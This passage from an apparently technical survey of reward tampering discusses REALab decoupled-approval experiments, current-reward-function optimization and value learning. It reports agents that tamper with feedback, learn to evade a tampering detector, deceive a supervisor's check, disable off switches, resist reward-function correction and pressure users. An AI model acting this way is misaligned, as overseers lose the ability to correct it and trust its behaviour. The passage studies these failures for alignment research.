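In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent sees a large room from a first-person view and has a fixed amount of time. Small apples in the room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which unlocks when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

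The supervisor was a neural network. Uesato and colleagues first trained an agent that received its true rewards directly, with no blocks in between. Its network estimates $Q(s,k)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $k$ in state $s$, and they defined approval as

$$\delta(s,k) = Q(s,k) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{k'} Q(s,k'),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of available actions. An action therefore gets positive approval if it is better than the average action in that state. They call this supervisor tampering-agnostic. The rewards it learned from never passed through the blocks, so it had no reason to score an action up or down for moving them.

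An episode counted as tampering if the true and received feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. The agent with secure rewards crossed this threshold in 6% of episodes even though it gained nothing from it, presumably because it sometimes bumped into the blocks. So 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering in this room.

| Agent on Unlock Door | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
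|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without importance weights | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary agent's true return was worth one small apple. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the secure agent and earned 93% of the secure agent's return, while the decoupled Q-learning agent earned 80%.

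These figures average only two training runs with different random seeds (three for the ordinary agent), with 5,000 test episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between seeds, except for the ordinary agent, where they differed by 20. Uesato and colleagues attribute the larger difference to that agent's corrupted returns, which were about 300 times the normal scale and made training unstable. Even so, the gap between 78% and 6% is too large to be due to chance.

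The decoupled Q-learning agent's 12% is harder to interpret. Rohin Shah suggests in the Alignment Newsletter that the excess over 6% could be noise, while Uesato and colleagues suspect that the importance weights work less well with a neural network than with a table. With 5,000 test episodes, the standard error of a 12% rate is under half a percentage point, so chance variation in testing can't explain the gap. Variation between training runs still could, since two seeds are little evidence of how large it is.

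Later experiments with more seeds back up the finding about ordinary reinforcement learning, although they don't test decoupled approval. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies bounded rewards modelled on homeostasis, the way a body keeps itself near a set point. All 80 agents in its four main set-ups tampered when they could. In one set-up only 1 of 20 runs solved the task, and in another none did, compared with all 20 when tampering was impossible. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) added a free reset action to a puzzle with a door and a key, and the number of runs that solved it fell from all 20 to 4. Late in training, those agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice, so how often an agent tampers can be a poor guide to how much damage the tampering does.

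### How much came from myopia

The coupled approval agents differ from the ordinary agent in that they receive approval instead of reward and optimize only the immediate score. With Q-learning, these changes cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling cut it further to 12%. About half of the further drop came from the importance weights. With policy gradients, the coupled approval agent tampered in 18% of episodes and the decoupled agent in 6%. Comparing these two with the ordinary agent is less direct, because the ordinary agent used Q-learning.

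Myopic training on approval therefore removed 52 to 60 percentage points of tampering, and decoupling removed another 12 to 14. Myopic training on approval also accounted for most of the gain in return. For policy gradients, decoupling raised the return only from 13.4 to 13.7, well within the variation between seeds. Some of the improvement came from the approval itself, because it was given by a network that could already do the task. Uesato and colleagues did not test approval without myopia or myopia without approval, so their results can't separate the two effects.

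The coupled agents' behaviour explains why myopia prevented so much tampering. Like the REALab agent that followed advice one step at a time, they tampered only when their route happened to pass a register, and then went back to the apples. They never detoured to a register, because no single step toward one raised the score for that step. If every opportunity to tamper lies far from the route the supervisor approves, myopic optimization alone may be enough to prevent tampering.

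How far this protection carries over depends on the size of an action. In REALab, each action is a brief movement, and an agent needs many of them to reach a register and move it. Scoring such small movements would be tedious for a supervisor, and Uesato and colleagues expect real applications to use larger actions, such as an instruction to a lower-level controller. But a single instruction can start a long series of movements that ends in tampering, and even a myopic agent would then receive one score for the whole series. Decoupling should matter more in that case, which the REALab experiments don't test.

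Decoupling added little in a second task, Seek-Avoid, where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The ordinary agent tampered in 68% of episodes and had a return of 1.6, while the secure agent tampered in 1% and had a return of 14.1. With policy gradients, the coupled and decoupled approval agents both tampered in 1% of episodes, and the coupled agent had a slightly higher return (14.4 against 13.7). With Q-learning, the decoupled agent tampered more often than the coupled agent (3% against 1%) but had a higher return (13.4 against 10.0). However, that coupled agent was the only one in the study whose return varied by more than 1 between seeds.

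The supervisor in this task was different because Uesato and colleagues had penalized it for tampering during its own training, using direct access to both the true and the received rewards. Its approval therefore already steered agents away from the blocks. When they used a tampering-agnostic supervisor instead, it tampered often, and so did the agents that learned from it. Decoupling can't prevent this because it delivers the supervisor's true approval. If the approved way of doing the task disturbs the blocks, an agent that learns perfectly will disturb them too.

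Myopia helped much less in the 1,000 random tabular environments of the previous section, where coupled approval succeeded in only 35%. Both the corruption and the transitions between states were random there, so tampering was always one step away, and almost any action changed the chance of landing in a state that inflated the score. On average, the coupled agents received higher approval than the decoupled ones, but their true approval was lower.

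In the imitation experiments, two agents that learned by copying a demonstrator earned a return of 14.0 on Unlock Door when the demonstrations were secure. When the demonstrations came through registers, one agent's return fell to about half of that and the other's to about a quarter. The register encoded the demonstrator's action as a whole number, so a shifted block turned it into a different action. Because approval is a score, the same shift only adds noise to it.

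### Training against a tampering detector

Uesato and colleagues also tried penalizing tampering. They trained a neural network to recognize it, using labelled runs of ordinary agents and of agents with secure rewards. They subtracted a penalty from the reward, proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering. If that estimate rose above 0.5, the episode ended, so that the agent could not keep tampering until the gains outweighed the penalty.

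In advance tests, the detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that had played no part in the detector's training. Adding the penalty to the agent with secure rewards cut accidental tampering from 6% to 2% and barely changed the return, which went from 14.8 to 14.4. The detector didn't end any of that agent's episodes early.

But after training against the detector, an agent with insecure rewards still tampered in 84% of episodes, with a return of 1.2. It learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, whereas the ordinary agent moves one block to where it wants it. In 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering an early end. The penalty didn't prevent tampering, but it probably didn't make it worse either, since the rise from 78% to 84% is small compared with the variation among ordinary agents.

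The agent took longer to find this loophole than the ordinary agent took to learn to tamper, so a developer who checked only early in training would have concluded that the penalty worked. The decoupled agents did far better, even though their supervisor made no attempt to discourage tampering.

Uesato and colleagues suggest a simpler use for a detector: deciding whether to release a trained agent. If the detector plays no part in training, then training does not reward the agent for evading it. This check covers only the forms of tampering possible in the test, and they leave open how a neural network trained under good safeguards would behave when it had a new opportunity to tamper.

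### When corruption depends on the query

Moving a block shifts the score by about the same amount whichever action the agent asked about, so REALab mostly tests decoupled approval on the kind of corruption its proof covers. But Uesato and colleagues count REALab among the settings where the proof's assumption fails. For example, knocking the query register could make the supervisor score a different action from the one the agent meant.

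The main worry in "Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval" is self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about the same action. Flattery might be an example, since a supervisor who has just been flattered may approve more of flattery without approving more of anything else.

The two-action example from the previous section, where the agent tampers with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, shows what happens. Write $F_T$ for the average feedback on queries about tampering and $F_G$ for the average on queries about the good action. Multiplying each average by the probability of the query and by its gradient gives an average update proportional to

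$$p(1-p)F_T - (1-p)\,p\,F_G = p(1-p)\left(F_T - F_G\right).$$

Training reinforces tampering whenever queries about it score higher on average than queries about the good action.

When tampering added 10 to every score, the good action always stayed ahead by 1. If it adds 10 only to queries about tampering, $F_T$ is still $10p$, but $F_G$ falls from $1 + 10p$ to just 1. The average update becomes

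$$p(1-p)(10p - 1),$$

which is positive exactly when $p > 0.1$. An agent that tampers half the time gets an average push of $+1$ toward more tampering. At $p = 0.05$ the push is about $-0.024$, so tampering slowly becomes rarer. The extra 10 counts only when the agent draws tampering both as its executed action and as its query, and an agent that rarely tampers rarely does that.

Decoupling still helps here, because coupled approval would give $9p(1-p)$, which favours tampering at every starting point. But the protection now depends on how often the agent tampers to begin with and on the size of the bonus for tampering. If the true approvals differ by $g$ and the bonus is $L$, the threshold is $g/L$. With $g = 1$, a bonus of 100 lowers the threshold to 1%, and a bonus of 1,000 lowers it to 0.1%. Under the additive assumption, the size of the corruption made no difference to the average update.

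These are averages, and a single random draw can push an agent past the threshold. Suppose the agent tampers with probability 0.05 and the step size is 0.1. On one step in 400, it draws tampering for both actions and receives a score of 10. The update raises $\theta$ by 0.95, which increases the probability of tampering to about 12%, where the average update favours tampering. Developers would normally use smaller steps and average over many samples, so a jump that large is unlikely in practice. But if a run starts near the threshold, chance could still determine whether the agent learns to tamper.

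Uesato and colleagues suspect that one could prove a weaker guarantee for cases like this, that updates point the right way with high probability as long as self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. The calculation supports this for two actions. For larger systems, the result depends on how widely the bonus applies. A language model almost never samples the same long answer twice, so a bonus for one particular answer would rarely apply. But if any flattering answer makes the supervisor rate all flattering answers higher, $p$ is the total probability of flattery, which could exceed the threshold before training starts.

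### Overwriting, rescaling and lasting persuasion

The same formula gives the result for other kinds of corruption in the two-action example.

| Effect of carrying out the tampering action | $F_T - F_G$ | When training reinforces tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every score | $-1$ | never |
| Replaces every score with a constant | $-(1-p)$ | never |
| Multiplies every score by 10 | $-(1+9p)$ | never |
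| Reverses the sign of every score | $2p-1$ | if $p > 0.5$ |
| Adds 10 to scores for tampering only | $10p-1$ | if $p > 0.1$ |
| Adds 10 to scores for tampering only, permanently | $9$, after the first time | always, after the first time |

Replacing every score with a constant, as in the example of the rewritten ratings file, is worse if the effect is permanent, because the learner soon has nothing to learn from. An agent that tampers on 1% of steps has about a 37% chance of still receiving real feedback after 100 steps, and less than a 1% chance after 500. Training stops even though no update favoured tampering. Resets between episodes prevent this in REALab. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah cites delegative reinforcement learning as an approach that does not rely on such resets.

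Tampering that rescales the scores is mostly harmless. If it multiplies every score by $m$, the average score for each query is $1 - p + pm$ times the true one. This factor is the same for every query because the agent draws the executed action independently of the query. If $m$ is positive, the average update has the right direction but the wrong size. With $m = 10$ and $p = 0.5$, it is 5.5 times the correct size, which could make training overshoot. If $m$ is negative, the average update reverses direction once $p$ exceeds $1/(1-m)$. When tampering only flips the sign ($m = -1$), this happens if the agent tampers more than half the time.

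Persuasion is the most worrying case, because a person who changes their mind may not change it back. Suppose that each time the agent tampers, the supervisor comes to favour tampering by 10 points, and that at every later step without fresh persuasion the effect wears off with probability $u$. In the long run, the supervisor is under the influence for a fraction

$$q = \frac{p}{p + u - pu}$$

of the time, and training reinforces tampering when $q$ exceeds 0.1. If the effect lasts a single step, $u$ is 1 and the threshold for $p$ is 10%, as before. If it lasts 100 steps on average, the threshold falls to about 0.11%. If it never wears off, there is no safe level. After the first success, queries about tampering score 10 whatever the agent is doing at the time, and the average update is $9p(1-p)$, exactly what coupled approval would give. Drawing the two actions separately breaks the link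 between the corruption and the query within a step, but this corruption is there on every step.

The persuasion may also raise the scores of actions other than the persuasion itself. If an assistant convinces its supervisor that short answers are always best, later queries about short answers will score higher, and the assistant will learn to be brief. This can happen even if training never rewarded the persuading, so an agent with no incentive to tamper can still learn from the wrong scores.

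*Alignment Tampering* describes a related weakness in the standard method of training language models on human preferences. The model writes the answers that people compare. If its biased answers also happen to be better, people choose them, and training strengthens the bias because the comparison records which answer won but not why. Having the model give the user one answer and submit another for rating would not help, because the bias is in the answer people rate.

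Kumar, Uesato and colleagues posted drafts of the REALab and decoupled approval papers on the forum LessWrong for comment. One reader liked the idea of treating feedback as part of the world, but was nervous about relying on a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is. This objection applies directly to query-dependent corruption, because the designer has to decide in advance how corruption can vary with the query, and the guarantee depends on that assumption being right. The decoupled approval paper gives a partial answer. Ordinary algorithms learn to tamper even when corruption takes this simple form, so an algorithm that handles it is a real improvement, and its designer doesn't need to list the actions that count as tampering. But this gives no assurance about a human supervisor who can be persuaded.

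### What the supervisor has to do

Shah argues that information about what counts as tampering has to come from somewhere, and that a human overseer is the natural source. Decoupled approval requires little from the overseer to deal with tampering, but for the rest of the task it requires more from them than ordinary training does.

One difficulty is that nobody sees what the query action leads to. A programming assistant might apply one change to a program and ask about another. The supervisor can see whether the first change passes its tests, but has to score the second by reading it. Running the second change in a separate copy of the program would help, as long as the change can't affect the feedback from there. A conversation with a particular person can't be copied this way. The supervisor could also judge the query action by the results of similar past actions, but the agent's earlier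 actions may have influenced the records of those results.

The simulated supervisor in REALab did not have this problem, because its network gave a value for every action without seeing the outcome. The returns in the table therefore show what decoupled approval achieves when the supervisor already judges actions well, but not whether a person could judge equally well from a description of an action that was never taken.

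The supervisor also has to foresee an action's later consequences when deciding whether to approve it. On Unlock Door, a supervisor who approved of going straight to the sensor would teach the agent to leave the small apples behind. An ordinary reward program would only have to count apples as the agent picked them up.

The simulated supervisor scored each action by what an expert would earn after taking it, but Uesato and colleagues note that the scores should ideally reflect what the learner would earn. A narrow ledge may be the best route for an expert but a bad one for a learner that keeps falling off. A person scoring actions for the learner would have to keep revising the scores as it improved, which is an unnatural way to supervise. Uesato and colleagues did not measure how much the difference between the two kinds of score matters.

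Larger actions would be easier to supervise, since a person can judge a proposed destination more readily than a motor command, but they weaken the protection that myopia provides. Uesato and colleagues also mention amplification, in which the learned agent assists its own supervisor. That may improve the scores, but it also gives the agent another way to influence them.

Another problem is the amount of feedback the agents used. The approval agents trained for eight hours on 80 parallel copies of the environment, or roughly 100 million steps in total. A person rating one query per second without a break would need more than three years to cover that many. Many runs levelled off much sooner, and Uesato and colleagues were interested in what agents eventually learn rather than how quickly. They acknowledge that their comparisons may not hold when feedback is scarce.

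They are more hopeful about approval in general. Other researchers have used approval to train agents to play the Atari game Bowling and simple 3D levels in Minecraft with less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Those agents also learned to reconstruct what they saw, which needs no ratings. Approval can require little feedback because it gives the learner direct information about how good an action was, and a supervisor can make the differences in score larger where the choice matters more. But people in that work rated actions the agents had carried out, so they could watch the results. Decoupling removes that advantage, and it also adds the noise calculated in the previous section whenever the agent tampers.

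## Scoring future plans with the present reward function

Decoupled approval needs a supervisor who scores individual actions. If the reward comes from a program instead, an agent can run that program on predicted futures. In current-reward-function optimization, the agent chooses plans by scoring their predicted futures with the current reward function. It can still rewrite the function, but a plan that does so gets no higher score for it, because the current version is still used for scoring.

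### Origins and the change of objective

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues trace the method to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem, in 2007, while designing Gödel machines. These are theoretical programs that can change any part of their own code, including the part that computes their reward. Schmidhuber proposed that such a program evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. Daniel Dewey, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring discussed the same kind of method in 2011. In 2012, Bill Hibbard addressed a related problem, in which an agent leaves the reward function alone but falsifies its inputs. It was often unclear what each proposal prevented and what it assumed, and Everitt and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to work this out.

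The change to the objective is small. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the reward function in force at step $t$, and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ for the reward it gives to the state $S_t$. In an episode of $m$ steps, a standard agent at step $k$ maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

whereas a current-reward-function agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

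The standard agent can increase its sum by changing the later reward functions $\Theta_{k+1}, \Theta_{k+2}, \ldots$. The current-reward agent's sum contains only $\Theta_k$, which the action at step $k$ comes too late to affect. A different $\Theta_k$ might well give the agent a higher score, but no directed path runs from the action to $\Theta_k$, so there is no control incentive on it. One can also read current-reward optimization as a path-specific objective that holds the reward function at its present state.

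### What the agent has to predict

At each step $k$, the simplest version of the agent does the following.

1. Observe the current state and the reward function $\Theta_k$.
2. For each plan under consideration, predict the states that would follow.
3. Score those states with $\Theta_k$ and add up the scores.
4. Carry out the first action of the plan with the highest total.
5. At the next step, begin again with the reward function then in force.

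Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only the rewards the agent receives. This procedure also requires that the agent be able to find out what reward the function would give to a state that has not happened. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this query access in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. A developer can provide this if the reward function is a program or a trained reward model. A human rater can't score thousands of imagined futures at every step, so the developer would first have to train a model of the rater.

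The agent's world model must predict states, not only rewards. A model trained to predict received rewards would learn that rewriting the reward function leads to high rewards, and an agent that ranked its plans by those predictions would again have an incentive to rewrite it. The predicted states must also include whatever the reward function uses, such as the number of diamonds in a certain place. Any error in the model becomes an error in the scores, and since the agent picks the plan with the highest score, it will tend to pick plans whose scores are too high.

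Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a small gridworld where, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, some of the rules are words on the board that the player can push around. The initial rules rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word so that rocks counted, and then gathered rocks. The current-reward-function agent didn't change the rule, and it collected less reward than the standard agent but did much better at the actual task of gathering diamonds.

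That agent had no world model. It learned to estimate how many rocks would end up in the goal area and, separately, how many diamonds would, and the current reward function determined which estimate it maximized. This shortcut works because the reward depends on just two counts. The score a neural network gives a whole conversation can't be reduced to such a short list of quantities. Everitt and colleagues expect that most algorithms with a world model could be converted to current-reward optimization fairly easily, but that those without one may be harder to convert.

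### Rocks and diamonds

The 2021 paper uses a similar gridworld in which the reward function is wrong from the start. In a simplified version, there is one rock and one diamond, and the agent is scored only on what it has gathered by the end. The user wants the diamond, but the present function gives +1 per rock and −1 per diamond. The agent can rewrite the function to give +1 per rock and +1 per diamond. It can also walk past the user, who will then correct the function to give −1 per rock and +1 per diamond.

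| Plan | Score for a standard agent | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the rock | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite the function, then gather both | 2 | 0 |
| Rewrite the function, then gather the rock | 1 | 1 |
| Pass the user, then gather the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Pass the user, then gather the rock | −1 | 1 |

The standard agent rewrites the reward function and gathers both the rock and the diamond, for a score of 2. The current-reward-function agent scores that plan at 0 because, under the present function, the diamond cancels out the rock, so it gathers only the rock.

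Rewriting the reward function and then gathering the rock scores the same as gathering the rock alone, so the agent has no reason either to rewrite the function or to avoid rewriting it. In the *Baba Is You* experiment, an agent that bumped into the reward word by accident would have switched to gathering rocks at the next step.

The agent also gathers the wrong object, because scoring plans with the present reward function removes the incentive to tamper with that function but does not correct it. Someone has to correct the function, and whether the agent lets them depends on how it assumes it will act after the change.

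### Protecting the reward function or accepting correction

A current-reward-function agent may pursue a different goal at every step. If the user corrects the reward function halfway through, the agent may carry rocks into the goal area and then carry them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning for it.

A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes its own later change of goal into account. In the example, it predicts that after passing the user it would go for the diamond, which the present function scores at −1. If it avoids the user, it will gather the rock and score 1. It therefore avoids the user, and would accept any detour that costs less than 2. The incentive runs along the path

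$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3,$$

from the first action through the next reward function to the next action, and from there to a state that the present function scores. Steve Omohundro made the general argument in 2008: an agent that will act on its future goals has a reason, by its present goals, to keep them from changing. The agent needs to protect only what matters to its plans. A correction that left its best plans as they were would not bother it.

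A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would keep following the present reward function even if that function changes. It scores "pass the user, then gather the rock" at 1, the same as gathering the rock by any other route. In the full gridworld, the user stands on the tile next to the agent's starting point, on the way to everything else, so the agent walks past. The user corrects the function, and at the next step the agent starts planning for the diamond. The designer intended the agent to mispredict its own behaviour in this way. Everitt and colleagues took this idea from work by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) on agents that do not learn to resist interruption.

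TI-ignoring agents are simpler to build because they don't need to predict how the reward function will change. A TI-considering agent has to work backwards from the last step, computing what it would do in every state under every possible reward function.

But the TI-ignoring agent accepts correction only because it is indifferent to changes in its reward function. If the user had stood a few tiles off the route, the agent would have gone straight to the rock and never received the correction. It would also be indifferent if a software fault or an intruder changed the function, while a TI-considering agent would guard against both. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

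### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues prove that a TI-considering agent's only incentive concerning the reward function is to preserve it, and that a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence it at all. Both results depend on the absence of certain arrows from the causal diagram, which is easy to overlook.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if other people or programs can read the function. Suppose a trading partner inspects the agent's code and cooperates only with agents whose reward function rewards fairness. The agent can then score higher under its present reward function by replacing it with one that appears to reward fairness.

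The reward function must be state-based, meaning that the reward for a future step depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function is in force then. Suppose a developer instead wrote a function that gives a reward of 1 at every step where the reward function in force at that step gives a high reward. Scoring plans with this function would bring back the incentive to tamper, because a plan would score higher if it changed later reward functions to give higher rewards.

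The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning that once the agent knows the state and its action, the reward functions it has seen so far don't help it predict what happens next. This assumption fails if, for example, a user tends to change the function just before a delivery arrives. A TI-considering agent may then have a reason to provoke changes and see how the user reacts. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't need the assumption, because it plans as if it would never see the later functions.

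These assumptions hold only approximately in many real settings. The privacy assumption looks especially doubtful for a widely used system, since its developers, users and other programs all react to its apparent goals.

### Which standard algorithms behave this way

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) provides the closest evidence on whether any common training algorithm ignores later changes to the reward function by default. It studies agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced by another, for example because a supervisor steps in. This differs from changing the reward function, but it raises the same question of whether the agent plans around the fact that its later behaviour will not be what it now prefers.

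The answer depends on a detail of the update. After each step, the algorithms in question move their value estimate for the last action toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next action. They differ in what they take the next action to be:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, whatever the agent actually does next.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's own policy, even if something else replaces it.
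- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent really carried out, including any replacement.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct if no intervention ever replaced the agent's actions, so both algorithms in effect ignore interventions. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that Virtual Sarsa's policy gradually comes to choose the highest-valued action. Empirical Sarsa takes future interventions into account but ignores any intervention on the current action, and in some environments it has no stable solution to converge to. Langlois and Everitt also tested an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by the total reward they collect and so takes all interventions into account.

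They ran all four algorithms in three small environments. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables an off switch. In another, a bottle of whisky gives a small immediate reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. In the third, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and can exploit a flaw in the reward function in either. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what it would do in the simulation, and aborts the episode if it would exploit the flaw there.

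| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the supervisor's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes | chooses the real task, tries to exploit it and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes | the same |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no | chooses the simulated task and exploits it |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no | behaves well in simulation, then exploits the real task |

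In the supervised task, each algorithm's 100 training runs all ended the same way. The real task gave a reward of 2 for honest work and 3 for exploiting the flaw, the simulated task gave 0 and 1, and an aborted episode carried a penalty of 3. Q-learning did very badly on reward, while the evolution strategy got the full 3 by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are still arguably preferable here, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

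No algorithm both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky. An agent that ignores interference with its later actions won't resist a supervisor, but it won't protect itself from damage either. Similarly, TI-ignoring agents won't protect their reward function from damage. To get both behaviors, a designer must decide in advance which kinds of interference the algorithm should treat as part of the world. To make the agent avoid the whisky, the designer only needs to record the action the agent chose instead of the one it carried out.

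From these results, Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering, and that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which learn about a policy other than the one they are following, may be naturally TI-ignoring. The on-policy/off-policy distinction probably doesn't exactly match this division, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. If Q-learning trains on the rewards it receives, it will learn that rewriting the reward function increases them, as the ordinary agent in REALab did, so the designer still has to compute the rewards with the present function.

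### Letting the agent learn its objective

A TI-ignoring agent accepts correction but never seeks it. An agent that is uncertain about its objective could do better by planning to learn what it is, as in Dewey's 2011 proposal for a value learner. *Value learners & wireheading* describes this agent as having a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating that distribution. The agent evaluates each possible future using the distribution it would have if that future came about.

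This creates a new opportunity for tampering, because the agent may be able to choose what it learns. Suppose there are three rocks and one diamond, and the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants rocks or diamonds. Each wanted object is worth 1, and each unwanted one is worth −1. The agent can ask a neutral question, which gets an honest answer, or a leading question, to which the user always answers "rocks". If the agent takes every answer at face value, the neutral question is equally likely to lead to a score of 3 or 1, for an average of 2. The leading question always leads to a score of 3, so the agent asks that one. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), named after this kind of problem, sets out when it arises for certain kinds of agent and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

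Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to make the learning process uninfluenceable, meaning that no action changes the reward function the agent can expect to end up with.

In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ as a fixed fact about the world and the user's answers $D$ as evidence about it. If its model of the user is right, it knows that the answer to the leading question would be "rocks" either way. The answer is then worthless as evidence, the agent would still be at fifty-fifty, and whatever it gathered would have an expected score of 0. The neutral question is worth 2, so it asks that one. More generally, for any policy $\pi$ the agent might follow,

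$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(\Theta_* \mid D) \mid \pi\right] = P(\Theta_*).$$

The agent's belief after getting an answer, averaged over the answers it might get, equals its belief beforehand. The agent can become more certain, but it can't expect to shift its belief in a direction it would like.

A programmer can easily get this wrong by having the agent form its best estimate of $\Theta_*$ from the data so far and score future plans with that estimate. This produces a TI-ignoring agent, which has no reason to ask questions. For questions to have value, each simulated future must include what the agent would learn in it.

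The weak point of direct learning is the model of how the user's answers depend on what the user wants. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this model from experience and the designer has to supply it. One suggestion is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of the task, but that assumption doesn't cover answers the agent has tampered with. Suppose that in the designer's model, people answer honestly however a question is worded. The agent then has no reason to prefer the leading question, but if it happens to ask that question, it will become convinced that the user wants rocks. Conversely, if the model treats a sincere correction as noise, the agent will ignore it.

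The other approach uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent predicts the real consequences of each plan but scores them with this counterfactual function. In the gridworld, an agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that the safe policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't require a hand-specified model of the user, provided that the agent can learn how the reward function is updated and that updates would happen the same way under the safe policy. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the safe policy would not have prompted. If a cleaning robot breaks a vase and its owner changes the reward function to protect vases, the robot may disregard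 the change because no vase would have broken under the safe policy.

Both approaches leave the agent with an incentive to seek information, which is usually welcome because it leads the agent to find out what the user wants. But in the example, an honest answer is worth 2 to the agent regardless of how the agent obtains it. If the reward doesn't count the user's discomfort, the agent may gain from pressuring a user who stays silent. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Both approaches can also require a lot of computation.

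One proposal is to combine uninfluenceable learning with a TI-ignoring attitude to the learning process itself. The agent would look ahead to what it might learn, but would not resist if the user replaced its learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch to a process that always returns the present reward function, and the agent would become an ordinary TI-ignoring one.

### Falsifying the inputs

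An agent can also leave the reward function intact and feed it false information. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. Current-reward-function optimization doesn't prevent this. If the present function rewards appearing to be at the destination, a predicted future in which the GPS falsely shows the car there will get a high score.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the gridworld in which the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain tile, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. A standard agent earns the most by covering all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

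If the agent steers by the same camera that the reward function uses, it has some reason to keep the lens uncovered, because otherwise it can't see where it is going. It no longer has this reason if the reward function uses a separate camera.

One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations instead of just the latest observation. In principle, such a function can always prevent this kind of tampering if some fixed policy reliably does the task, because it could give reward only while the agent follows exactly that policy. In the gridworld, the policy is to step up, step right and stop. But a designer who already knew the right policy could program it directly. The practical difficulty is to write a function that rewards success by any route without also rewarding tampering.

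In 2012, Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs. An agent that predicts its future observations usually keeps a summary of what it has seen, called a belief state, and the reward function can take this summary as its input. In the gridworld, the agent can clear its lens by trying to add a fifth fake. To predict what it would then see, it has to track where the real diamond is, even while the lens is covered. If the reward is based on that belief, the agent gets reward for moving the real diamond but none for pictures of one.

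However, retraining can change how a predictive model represents beliefs. For example, one model may represent 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as $(0.9, 0.1)$, while a retrained model represents the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function that uses the first number would then reward the opposite outcome. The agent must therefore plan for changes to its predictive model as well as to its reward function, and it has the same two options. A TI-considering agent may try to prevent retraining, while a TI-ignoring agent evaluates plans with its present model and has no incentive to influence later ones, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the predictive model is private.

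Belief-based rewards also need a function that can read the agent's beliefs correctly, which is an unsolved problem for large neural networks. An agent could still gain from entering belief states that the function misreads. The agent's observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether the task is going well. If nothing could ever clear the lens, a model trained only to predict observations would not need to keep track of the real diamond. Everitt and colleagues show that combining belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring planning produces an agent that, under their assumptions, has no incentive to tamper with either the function or its inputs.

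### Whether present preferences deserve this authority

If the reward function represents what a person wants, scoring plans with the present function gives the person's present preferences authority over the future. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object that those preferences may not deserve that authority. They model a person as having a cognitive state, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each state has its own reward function, and an AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

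In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but once converted he would rate each further showing at +100. An agent that maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it would convert him, because it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, for a total of +100 over three steps. A TI-ignoring agent that uses his present preferences does not show him the theories.

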